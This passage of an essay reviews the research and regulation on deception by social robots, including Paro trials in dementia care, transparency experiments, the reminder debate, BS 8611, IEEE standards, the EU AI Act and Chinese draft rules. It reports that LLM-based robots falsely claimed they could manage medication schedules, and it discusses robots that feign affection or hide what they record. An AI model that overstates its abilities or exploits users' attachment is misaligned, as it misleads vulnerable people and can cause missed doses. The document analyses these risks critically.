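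Moyle and colleagues (2017) made a more useful comparison in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*. They studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. One group spent time with Paro, another with the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and the rest had their usual care. The sessions lasted 15 minutes and took place three times a week for ten weeks, with no member of staff leading them.

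In video recordings, people with the working Paro looked at it and talked to it more than people with the switched-off seal did. The working Paro also did better than usual care on pleasure and agitation, but not significantly better than the switched-off seal on either. A standard questionnaire about agitation showed no difference between any of the groups.

The robot's movements and sounds seem to hold people's attention, but there is little sign that they calm people more than a soft toy does. That counts against the Sparrows' view that the comfort depends on believing the robot cares, but it does not refute it, because a person with dementia can mistake a motionless toy for a living animal, just as some mistake dolls for babies. The researchers measured engagement, mood and agitation, not what people believed. A home that mainly wants to soothe its residents should probably try the toy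 first, though there is a better case for the robot if the aim is to draw out a withdrawn resident.

The same comparison would also help regulators. According to UnHerd, Tombot wants the US Food and Drug Administration to approve its robot dog Jennie as a treatment for people with dementia. Evidence that Jennie is better than nothing would not show that the robot needs to seem alive.

Smaller studies add little. Wang and colleagues found many reports of better mood and less loneliness, but only nine of the 26 studies they reviewed measured changes numerically, and few of those changes were statistically significant. Cruz-Sandoval and colleagues (2020) did find significantly fewer delusions and less agitation among people who had sessions with a talking robot called Eva. However, the study had only nine participants, and the sessions included music, reminiscence and relaxation, any of which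 could have helped.

### What people with dementia take the robots to be

Wang and colleagues investigated whether people with dementia are actually deceived by robots. They searched six databases for research from the previous ten years and narrowed 991 results to 26 studies, which covered 558 people with dementia and 21 robots. Twelve of the robots resembled animals or other living creatures, and eight were humanlike.

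Only seven of the reviewed studies reported how staff or researchers introduced the robot. In four they said plainly that it was a robot, in two they left the matter open, and in one they treated it like a human baby. Thirteen studies reported how staff talked about the robot during the sessions. In eight, staff described it neutrally or truthfully, and in five they kept up the illusion. Some did both. In a hospital study by Hung and colleagues, for example, staff told a patient called Max that Paro was a social robot with sensors in its whiskers. They also told him, "I think it likes you," and he later came to think so too.

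None of the 26 studies reported a debriefing, in which researchers would explain afterwards what the robot was. Wang and colleagues point out that some researchers may have held one without reporting it. Without a debriefing, anyone who formed a false belief during a study may have kept it.

The review sorts people's responses into six patterns.

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Attributing biological traits | People thought a switched-off robot might be "sick" |
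| Attributing an age or gender | Someone guessed that the humanoid robot Pepper was eleven or twelve years old |
| Attributing mental capacities | Max decided from Paro's cooing and gaze that it liked him |
| Assigning a social role | Someone treated a remotely operated robot as a student and discussed literature with it |
| Showing empathy and giving care | A woman with severe dementia tried to undress a crying baby robot, apparently to check its nappy |
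| Shifting between machine and living being | Someone told Paro "I love you" and also pointed out its batteries |

Caring for a robot can be a pleasure, but it can also cause distress. Pike and colleagues (2021) gave people with dementia a robot cat, and some of them took its meowing as a request and became upset when they could not work out how to meet it. In a study by Thunberg and colleagues (2020), a person screamed and went looking for a robot dog after staff had taken it away to clean it and change its battery. These cases support the Sharkeys' worry that people will become anxious about a robot's welfare. In a milder case, Sherry Turkle watched a woman stroke the robot Paro and tell it that it was sad. The woman's son had abandoned her, and Turkle thought she was trying to comfort herself as well as the robot.

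Some people's perceptions also changed over time. One person recognised a robot cat as a machine on some days and took it for a real cat on others, depending partly on its purring and breathing. Carers in Thunberg's study said that most residents understood that the robot pets were not real, but often changed their minds when the pets moved. The answer to whether a resident has been deceived may therefore change from one day to the next.

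### When does a response show a false belief?

Most of these responses prove little on their own, since people without dementia also name robots and feel sorry for them. Wang and colleagues therefore separate willing suspension of disbelief from cases where the person does not know what the robot is. They explain the difference with dual-process theory, a psychological theory of two kinds of thinking. Intuitive thinking is fast and automatic, and relies on cues such as a purr or a smile. Reflective thinking is slower and can check a first impression. A healthy adult may feel for a moment that a robot cat is content and then remember that it is a machine. Wang and colleagues suggest that a person with dementia forms a false belief when reflection fails to correct the intuition, which may happen on some days and not others.

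This explains the shifting perceptions well, and accounts for ordinary owners' reactions better than Sparrow's idea that they hold subconscious beliefs. A person who smiles at a robot dog is reacting intuitively, but if she would readily say that the dog feels nothing, there is no reason to think she is deluded.

The account is much harder to apply. Someone who puts food in front of a robot cat may believe it is hungry or may be enjoying a game, and an observer may be unable to tell which. Most of the evidence comes from researchers and carers who watched the sessions, rather than from the people with dementia. Wang and colleagues want future studies to ask them, which should be possible with many people who have mild dementia. People with severe dementia are probably the easiest to deceive, but they made up only 13% of the participants whose dementia severity the studies recorded.

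For similar reasons, these studies can't show which features of a robot cause false beliefs. Wang and colleagues suspect that several features work together, such as soft fur, purring and a body that people can hold like a pet. They also suspect that large eyes and babyish proportions trigger a caregiving urge that can override a person's knowledge that the robot is a machine. But the robots they reviewed combined many features, and staff presented them in different ways. To find out whether purring matters, researchers would need to give similar people the same robot cat with and without the purr and ask what they thought it was.

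Wang and colleagues would still accept an unwitting deception if its therapeutic benefits greatly exceeded the ethical risks, but they leave open who should decide this. For now, they advise staff to consider the person's condition that day and to mention some of the robot's functions when introducing it. If the person takes it for an animal, staff can go along with this but should not encourage it. By this advice, Max's carers were right to mention the sensors but should not have told him that Paro liked him.

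### Emotional robots and healthy older adults

van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, tested emotional display on older people without dementia. Alan Winfield, one of the drafters of Principle 4, was among the researchers. Fourteen residents of two retirement villages, aged 61 to 90, completed the study. Each had eight short sessions over four weeks in which Pepper taught them about the wonders of the ancient and modern worlds. Ten of them had four sessions with an emotional version of Pepper, which changed its voice and gestures to seem happy or sad, and four with a neutral version. The other four people met only the neutral one.

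Among the ten who met both versions, Pepper's display of emotion did not significantly affect how they rated the robot or how attached they became. They saw Pepper as more of a social being than the other four did, but the groups were so small that this result is fragile. Attachment was mostly low to medium and did not grow over time. Two people who had met the emotional version were highly attached at the first measurement, after four sessions, and remained so.

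At the end, the researchers explained emotional deception and asked whether Pepper had been deceptive. Three of the fourteen participants said yes, but all three found this acceptable because they thought the robot would otherwise have been too machine-like and less pleasant to deal with. Two of the three were the people who had become highly attached. Most of the others said they thought of Pepper as a machine.

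These results are reassuring about a polite robot tutor, but they are much weaker evidence about a companion. The researchers deliberately kept the emotional display mild and judged its effects indirectly, through questionnaires about acceptance and perception. Thirteen of the participants had a partner and said they were not lonely, so the study included few of the people most likely to want a robot friend.

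### Robots that can hold a conversation

Only six of the 21 robots in Wang's review could speak, and the studies appeared between 2014 and 2023. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now let robots talk about almost anything. This makes the Sharkeys' worry about misplaced trust more pressing. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide (2024) found that robots running on such models assured users that they could manage medication schedules, and even offered to do so, although they could not. Someone who believed this might miss a dose, whether or not she thought the robot was fond of her. Danaher is usually lenient when a robot signals a capacity it lacks, but this robot would fail his test of consistent behaviour because the reminders would never come, and by then the user might already have been harmed.

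*The use of deception in dementia-care robots* points out that language models also make it easier for robots to tell the kind of lie that carers tell. A resident may ask a talking robot when her dead mother is coming. A good carer knows whether the truth would make her grieve again, and whether a question about her mother's cooking would distract her as well as a lie would, but the robot's maker doesn't. If a home wanted the robot to answer "tomorrow", Abdool's conditions would require someone who knows the resident to decide first whether it should.

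## Can a robot's machine nature be made plain enough to protect its users?

Principle 4 says that a robot's machine nature should be transparent, but users may also need to know what the robot can sense and record, and whose interests it serves. A woman whose companion robot says "I missed you" may know that it is a machine but not that its camera keeps filming when its eyes turn away, or that the manufacturer may use her affection to sell her an upgrade. She would not learn either fact from a label reading "this is a robot".

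### What a robot can sense

People protect their privacy by guessing what others can perceive. They draw the curtains, whisper or step out of someone's line of sight. Schafer and Edwards point out that these habits fail against a machine that can sense heat or smell. A robot with eyes may mislead people further, because they tend to assume that it sees through those eyes and sees only what a human could. Schafer and Edwards admit that this claim needs stronger evidence.

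They would extend Principle 4 to forbid designs that mislead users about a robot's senses. A robot that senses all around itself in infrared should not have forward-facing, mammal-like eyes unless something else makes its actual senses obvious. They cite the UK Information Commissioner's guidance on body-worn cameras, which calls for clear signs, for example on the wearer's uniform, showing that the camera is recording and whether it records sound.

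This amendment would be easier to apply than the current wording, because an inspector can check whether a camera is on without deciding what counts as a feeling. It would also cover Danaher's example of hidden state deception, the averted eyes, whether or not the user was vulnerable.

However, openness can make a robot less safe. Schafer and Edwards imagine a self-driving robot that slows down when its sensors detect people. Vandals who can see the sensors can paint over them, so the designer has a reason to hide them. Schafer and Edwards suggest a bargain in which the public leaves the sensors alone and the robot collects only the data it needs to move safely, then deletes it. That might work in the street, but few people vandalise their own robots at home, so safety is a weak reason to hide a camera there.

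A person with dementia may also be unable to understand or remember signs. It would be better for the robot to work the way she naturally assumes it does, for example by not recording while its eyes are closed. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, call this match between a robot's appearance and its abilities "design congruence". They think every social robot falls short of it to some degree, and advise designers to avoid mismatches in anything that matters to a user's consent. By that standard, a fake smile is more acceptable than closing its eyes while still recording.

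### Whose interests a robot serves

The roboticist Matthias Scheutz (2011), in *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, was concerned about attachments that a robot cannot return. In one of his examples, a hacker takes over a personal robot and uses its owner's trust to sell her things. Guilt or empathy might stop a human friend from doing this, but not the robot. The manufacturer could also exploit the owner's trust this way, without having to hack the robot.

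A notice that the company earns money from the robot's recommendations would help someone who is still choosing what to buy more than an owner who is already attached to the robot. Berzuk and colleagues also note that many contracts are take-it-or-leave-it. Parents who think their autistic child needs a particular robot must accept the company's terms or go without, however clearly the company states them.

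Berzuk and colleagues see a better model in the law on bars. A bar profits from selling alcohol, which weakens its customers' judgement, so the law gives the bar a duty to take steps for their safety. A company that sells an endearing robot also profits from lowering people's guard, and Berzuk and colleagues argue that it should be accountable in proportion to the risk it creates. This would protect the woman even if she never read about how the company makes its money.

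### Do reminders work?

According to the Sharkeys, Scheutz also suggested legally requiring robots to remind their users continuously that they are only machines and have no emotions. The Sharkeys doubt this would prevent attachment, and think it might spoil the comfort an anxious person gets from a robot pet.

*Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) reports the best test of their first doubt. In the study, 144 Dutch schoolchildren aged eight and nine each spent about twelve minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that chatted, told a story and danced. An experimenter interrupted 14 times, telling half of the children what the robot lacked, for instance by explaining that someone had put the story into its computer beforehand, and telling the others unrelated facts, such as which creatures appear in fairy tales. The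 robot said the same things to both groups.

The explanations strongly affected what the children believed. On a five-point scale, their average rating of how alive the robot was fell from 2.95 in the comparison group to 1.79 in the informed group. Trust fell less, from 4.33 to 3.89. Closeness averaged 3.89 and 3.75, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Some children may have been repeating what they had just heard, since one questionnaire closely matched the explanations. But ratings also fell on a second measure with different wording. The closeness result supports the Sharkeys, although twelve minutes with a robot is weak evidence about a bond that has lasted for months. The drop in trust counts in favour of reminders, because a reminder that makes an owner warier of her robot's advice reduces one of the dangers that worry the Sharkeys most, even if she stays fond of the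 robot.

The content of a reminder seems to matter. In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, researchers introduced a robot to young children as either a social being or a machine before a ten-minute game. The two groups differed only subtly in where they looked, but more parents in the social group said that their children had been less shy and more talkative with the robot. Van Straten and colleagues report that such an introduction did not change what children said about the robot's mind. They also report that in another study, children credited a robot with feelings and free will even after watching someone program it. Children can evidently believe both that people built a robot and that it has a mind, so telling them that it cannot feel sad is probably more informative than telling them that it is a machine.

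Who explains the robot's limits may also matter. Van Straten and colleagues had a human give the explanations because a robot that described its own limits would seem self-aware. Scheutz's robot would have this problem.

Designers could instead avoid creating the false impression. When the makers of the home robot Jibo announced that they would shut down its servers, the robot told its owners that its time with them had been a pleasure. Van Maris, Zook and colleagues object in *The Need for Ethical Principles and Guidelines in Social Robots* that this suggested understanding and feelings that Jibo did not have. They propose that robots should give no personal opinions and should say "I" only for practical information, as in "I will bring you a glass of water". A robot would announce that it was a robot only when its inner state or intentions were ambiguous. These rules would prevent a robot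 from saying "I missed you", so they would be better suited to a robot that fetches things than to one that people buy for company.

States including New York and California are asking companies to remind users that chatbots are not real (WUWM, 2026). Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo criticised such policies in an opinion paper in February 2026. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they think it is a mistake to expect reminders to do much to protect people who knowingly seek out a chatbot to talk to, and they fear that reminders could deepen the distress of those who are already isolated. Their paper is an argument rather than an experimental result, and they are calling for research on how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them (Michigan State University, 2026).

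Their argument probably applies even more to robots, since Berzuk and colleagues cite studies in which people reacted more strongly to a robot in the room than to a character on a screen. It also raises a problem in dementia care, where a resident who forgets each reminder may be disappointed again by the next one.

People may know and remember that a robot is a machine and still not act on that knowledge. Berzuk and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot urged people to continue with a menial task they were free to stop at any time. Nearly half obeyed. Some said they obeyed because they thought a robot could not respond to anything unexpected, so knowing that it was a machine had made them more compliant. Carli, in *Social robotics and deception*, likewise finds no proof that more information always makes users more aware.

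### Showing how a robot works

A robot could also display what it is doing and why. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson tested this in *Improving Robot Transparency* (2017), which took Principle 4 as its starting point. They used R5, a small tracked robot that searches an area for people. R5 has six basic drives, including avoiding obstacles, detecting humans and sleeping to save its battery. A screen showed these drives as a diagram and highlighted the active one.

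In an online experiment, 45 people watched a video of R5, about half of them with the diagram. In the other experiment, 55 adults watched the robot itself at a science centre in Bristol, some with the diagram shown on a screen. Everyone then described what the robot was doing, and their answers were marked for accuracy. In the online experiment, the researcher marking them did not know who had seen the diagram. The diagram nearly doubled the average score, from 1.86 to 3.39 out of six for the video and from 1.89 to 3.52 for the real robot.

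Better understanding did not make R5 seem more like a machine. Among those who watched the video, 65% of people who saw the diagram said the robot was thinking, compared with 36% of those who did not. At the science centre, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Wortham and colleagues suggest that people were surprised by how many steps it takes to cross a room. Some participants still misunderstood the robot badly. One with a science or engineering background wondered whether it was about to throw something into a bucket.

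Wortham and Rogers found in *The Muttering Robot* that having a robot speak its decisions aloud improved understanding about as much as the screen did. *Using Other Minds*, a University of Bath thesis, reports similar benefits from both methods in a diverse international sample.

These studies show that ordinary people can learn a good deal about a robot in a few minutes, but R5 did not simulate friendship. Nobody has shown that a diagram of a companion robot's drives would weaken its owner's attachment to it. The diagram might reveal whose interests the robot serves, but only if its makers included commercial goals, such as selling a subscription, among the drives.

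### Making sellers prove a benefit

The Sharkeys would rather put the burden of proof on manufacturers and sellers, just as drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe and works before they sell it. The Sharkeys would prohibit robots for sensitive uses, such as the care of babies, young children and vulnerable older people, unless there was convincing evidence that the robots improved well-being. Sellers might also have to show that a robot would not cause psychological harm or undermine human rights.

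A quality mark would show buyers that a robot had passed a set of ethical checks. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics ran a pilot for such a mark, based on eight principles: security, safety, privacy, fairness, sustainability, accountability, transparency and well-being. The Sharkeys would add the risks of deception to these. They also suggest laws to stop robots that pose as friends from using people's data to manipulate them, and limits on exaggerated advertising, such as the claim that the toy robot Cozmo had "real emotions".

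This plan has a large advantage over reminders because it does not depend on the user understanding or remembering anything. But much of the harm depends on how people use a robot after they buy it. A robot seal that passed every check could still give a family an excuse to visit less. A mark would also go out of date if a software update changed what a talking robot says. Regulators would need to repeat the checks after major updates and set conditions on use as well as sale. They should also ask for evidence as rigorous as the trial that compared Paro with the same robot switched off.

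### Four levels of deception

Some uses may justify more pretence than others. In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) sort robots and chatbots by what they are presented as having: humanlike features, agency (acting on goals of their own) and selfhood (having a lasting identity, emotions or desires).

| Level | What the system claims | Example | When they might allow it |
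|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing humanlike | A plain robot vacuum cleaner | Cleaning, delivery, search and rescue |
| 1: transparent | Humanlike features, while stating that it is a machine | "Remember, I am just a robot but my calculations recommend..." | Most applications |
| 2: implicit | Humanlike features and agency, without correcting the user | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you! Keep going!" | Where there is a strong reason, such as better learning or health |
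| 3: explicit | Selfhood as well | "You have to take your medication. I'll be very upset if you don't" | Rare emergencies, where it is absolutely necessary |

They would require explicit consent from the user or a guardian at every level, given in a conversation about the aims and risks rather than through a clause in a user agreement.

The framework makes designers justify each humanlike feature, which Principle 4 does not. But Babel and colleagues define deception inconsistently. They call it a deliberate act to make someone believe something untrue, yet they also count humanlike design that misleads people unintentionally. They could drop "deliberate" and agree with the Sharkeys, or keep it and call the unintentional cases something else.

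The boundaries between levels are also unclear. "I believe in you" sounds like a claim to have beliefs, which should put the coach at Level 3. A vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" is at Level 3, but Babel and colleagues would return it to Level 1 if it added that it was joking and could not really love things. The experiment with Nao gives some reason to doubt that such a disclaimer is enough, because corrections changed what the children believed about the robot but not how close they felt to it.

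The levels also cover only what a robot claims to be. A silent vacuum cleaner at Level 0 could still map someone's home and send the plan to advertisers, so the framework needs separate rules about sensors and commercial interests.

### Standards

Standards give designers more detail than Principle 4, but they are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The British Standards Institution published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, in 2016 and replaced it with a second edition in 2023. According to van Maris and colleagues, the first edition lists deception and anthropomorphism among the ethical hazards of robots and suggests ways to reduce the harm. It counts deception as a hazard whether or not anyone intends it, so it covers more than Principle 4, which is limited to exploitation. It has a guideline on deception but none on anthropomorphism.

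The engineering body IEEE has two relevant standards. IEEE 7001, from 2021, sets out testable levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators. It provides a way to check whether a robot is transparent enough, which Principle 4 lacks. IEEE 7014, from 2024, covers systems that detect or simulate emotions, so it applies to the "illusion of emotions" in the public version of Principle 4 even when nobody is exploiting that illusion.

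### Laws

The European Union's AI Act is binding and covers AI in physical robots as well as chatbots. A toy that only plays recorded phrases may fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for this duty. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. That exception makes sense for most buyers, but a robot seal may be obviously artificial to a visitor and not to a resident with dementia. The Act's preamble says providers should take account of age and disability when a system is meant for such groups, which should narrow the exception in a care home. Article 50 also requires those who use emotion-recognition systems to tell the people concerned.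 It does not generally require anyone to reveal a robot's cameras or the commercial purpose of its displays of affection, though data protection and consumer law may cover some of this.

Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, comes closer to the prohibition in Principle 4. It bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It is wider than Principle 4 in that it requires no deception, and it covers harmful effects that nobody intended. A company that charges a lonely man a small monthly fee to keep his robot "happy" would violate Principle 4 but might not cause enough harm to violate Article 5.

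Babel and colleagues suggest that Level 3 systems may already be illegal under these articles. Some may be, but claiming to have feelings does not by itself make a system illegal. A robot could tell its owner that it was an AI, then say "I'll miss you", and comply with both articles if no significant harm was likely.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules with more specific protections for users of AI services that imitate human personality and engage people emotionally. Providers would have to tell users that they were dealing with AI, remind them if they showed signs of dependence, and prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. They would also have to help older users name an emergency contact, and could not offer them a simulation of a relative. Principle 4 prohibits such a simulation only if someone uses it to exploit the older person,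 whereas the draft would ban even one that a family had requested as a comfort. The draft would probably cover a talking companion robot, but probably not Paro, because it imitates a seal.
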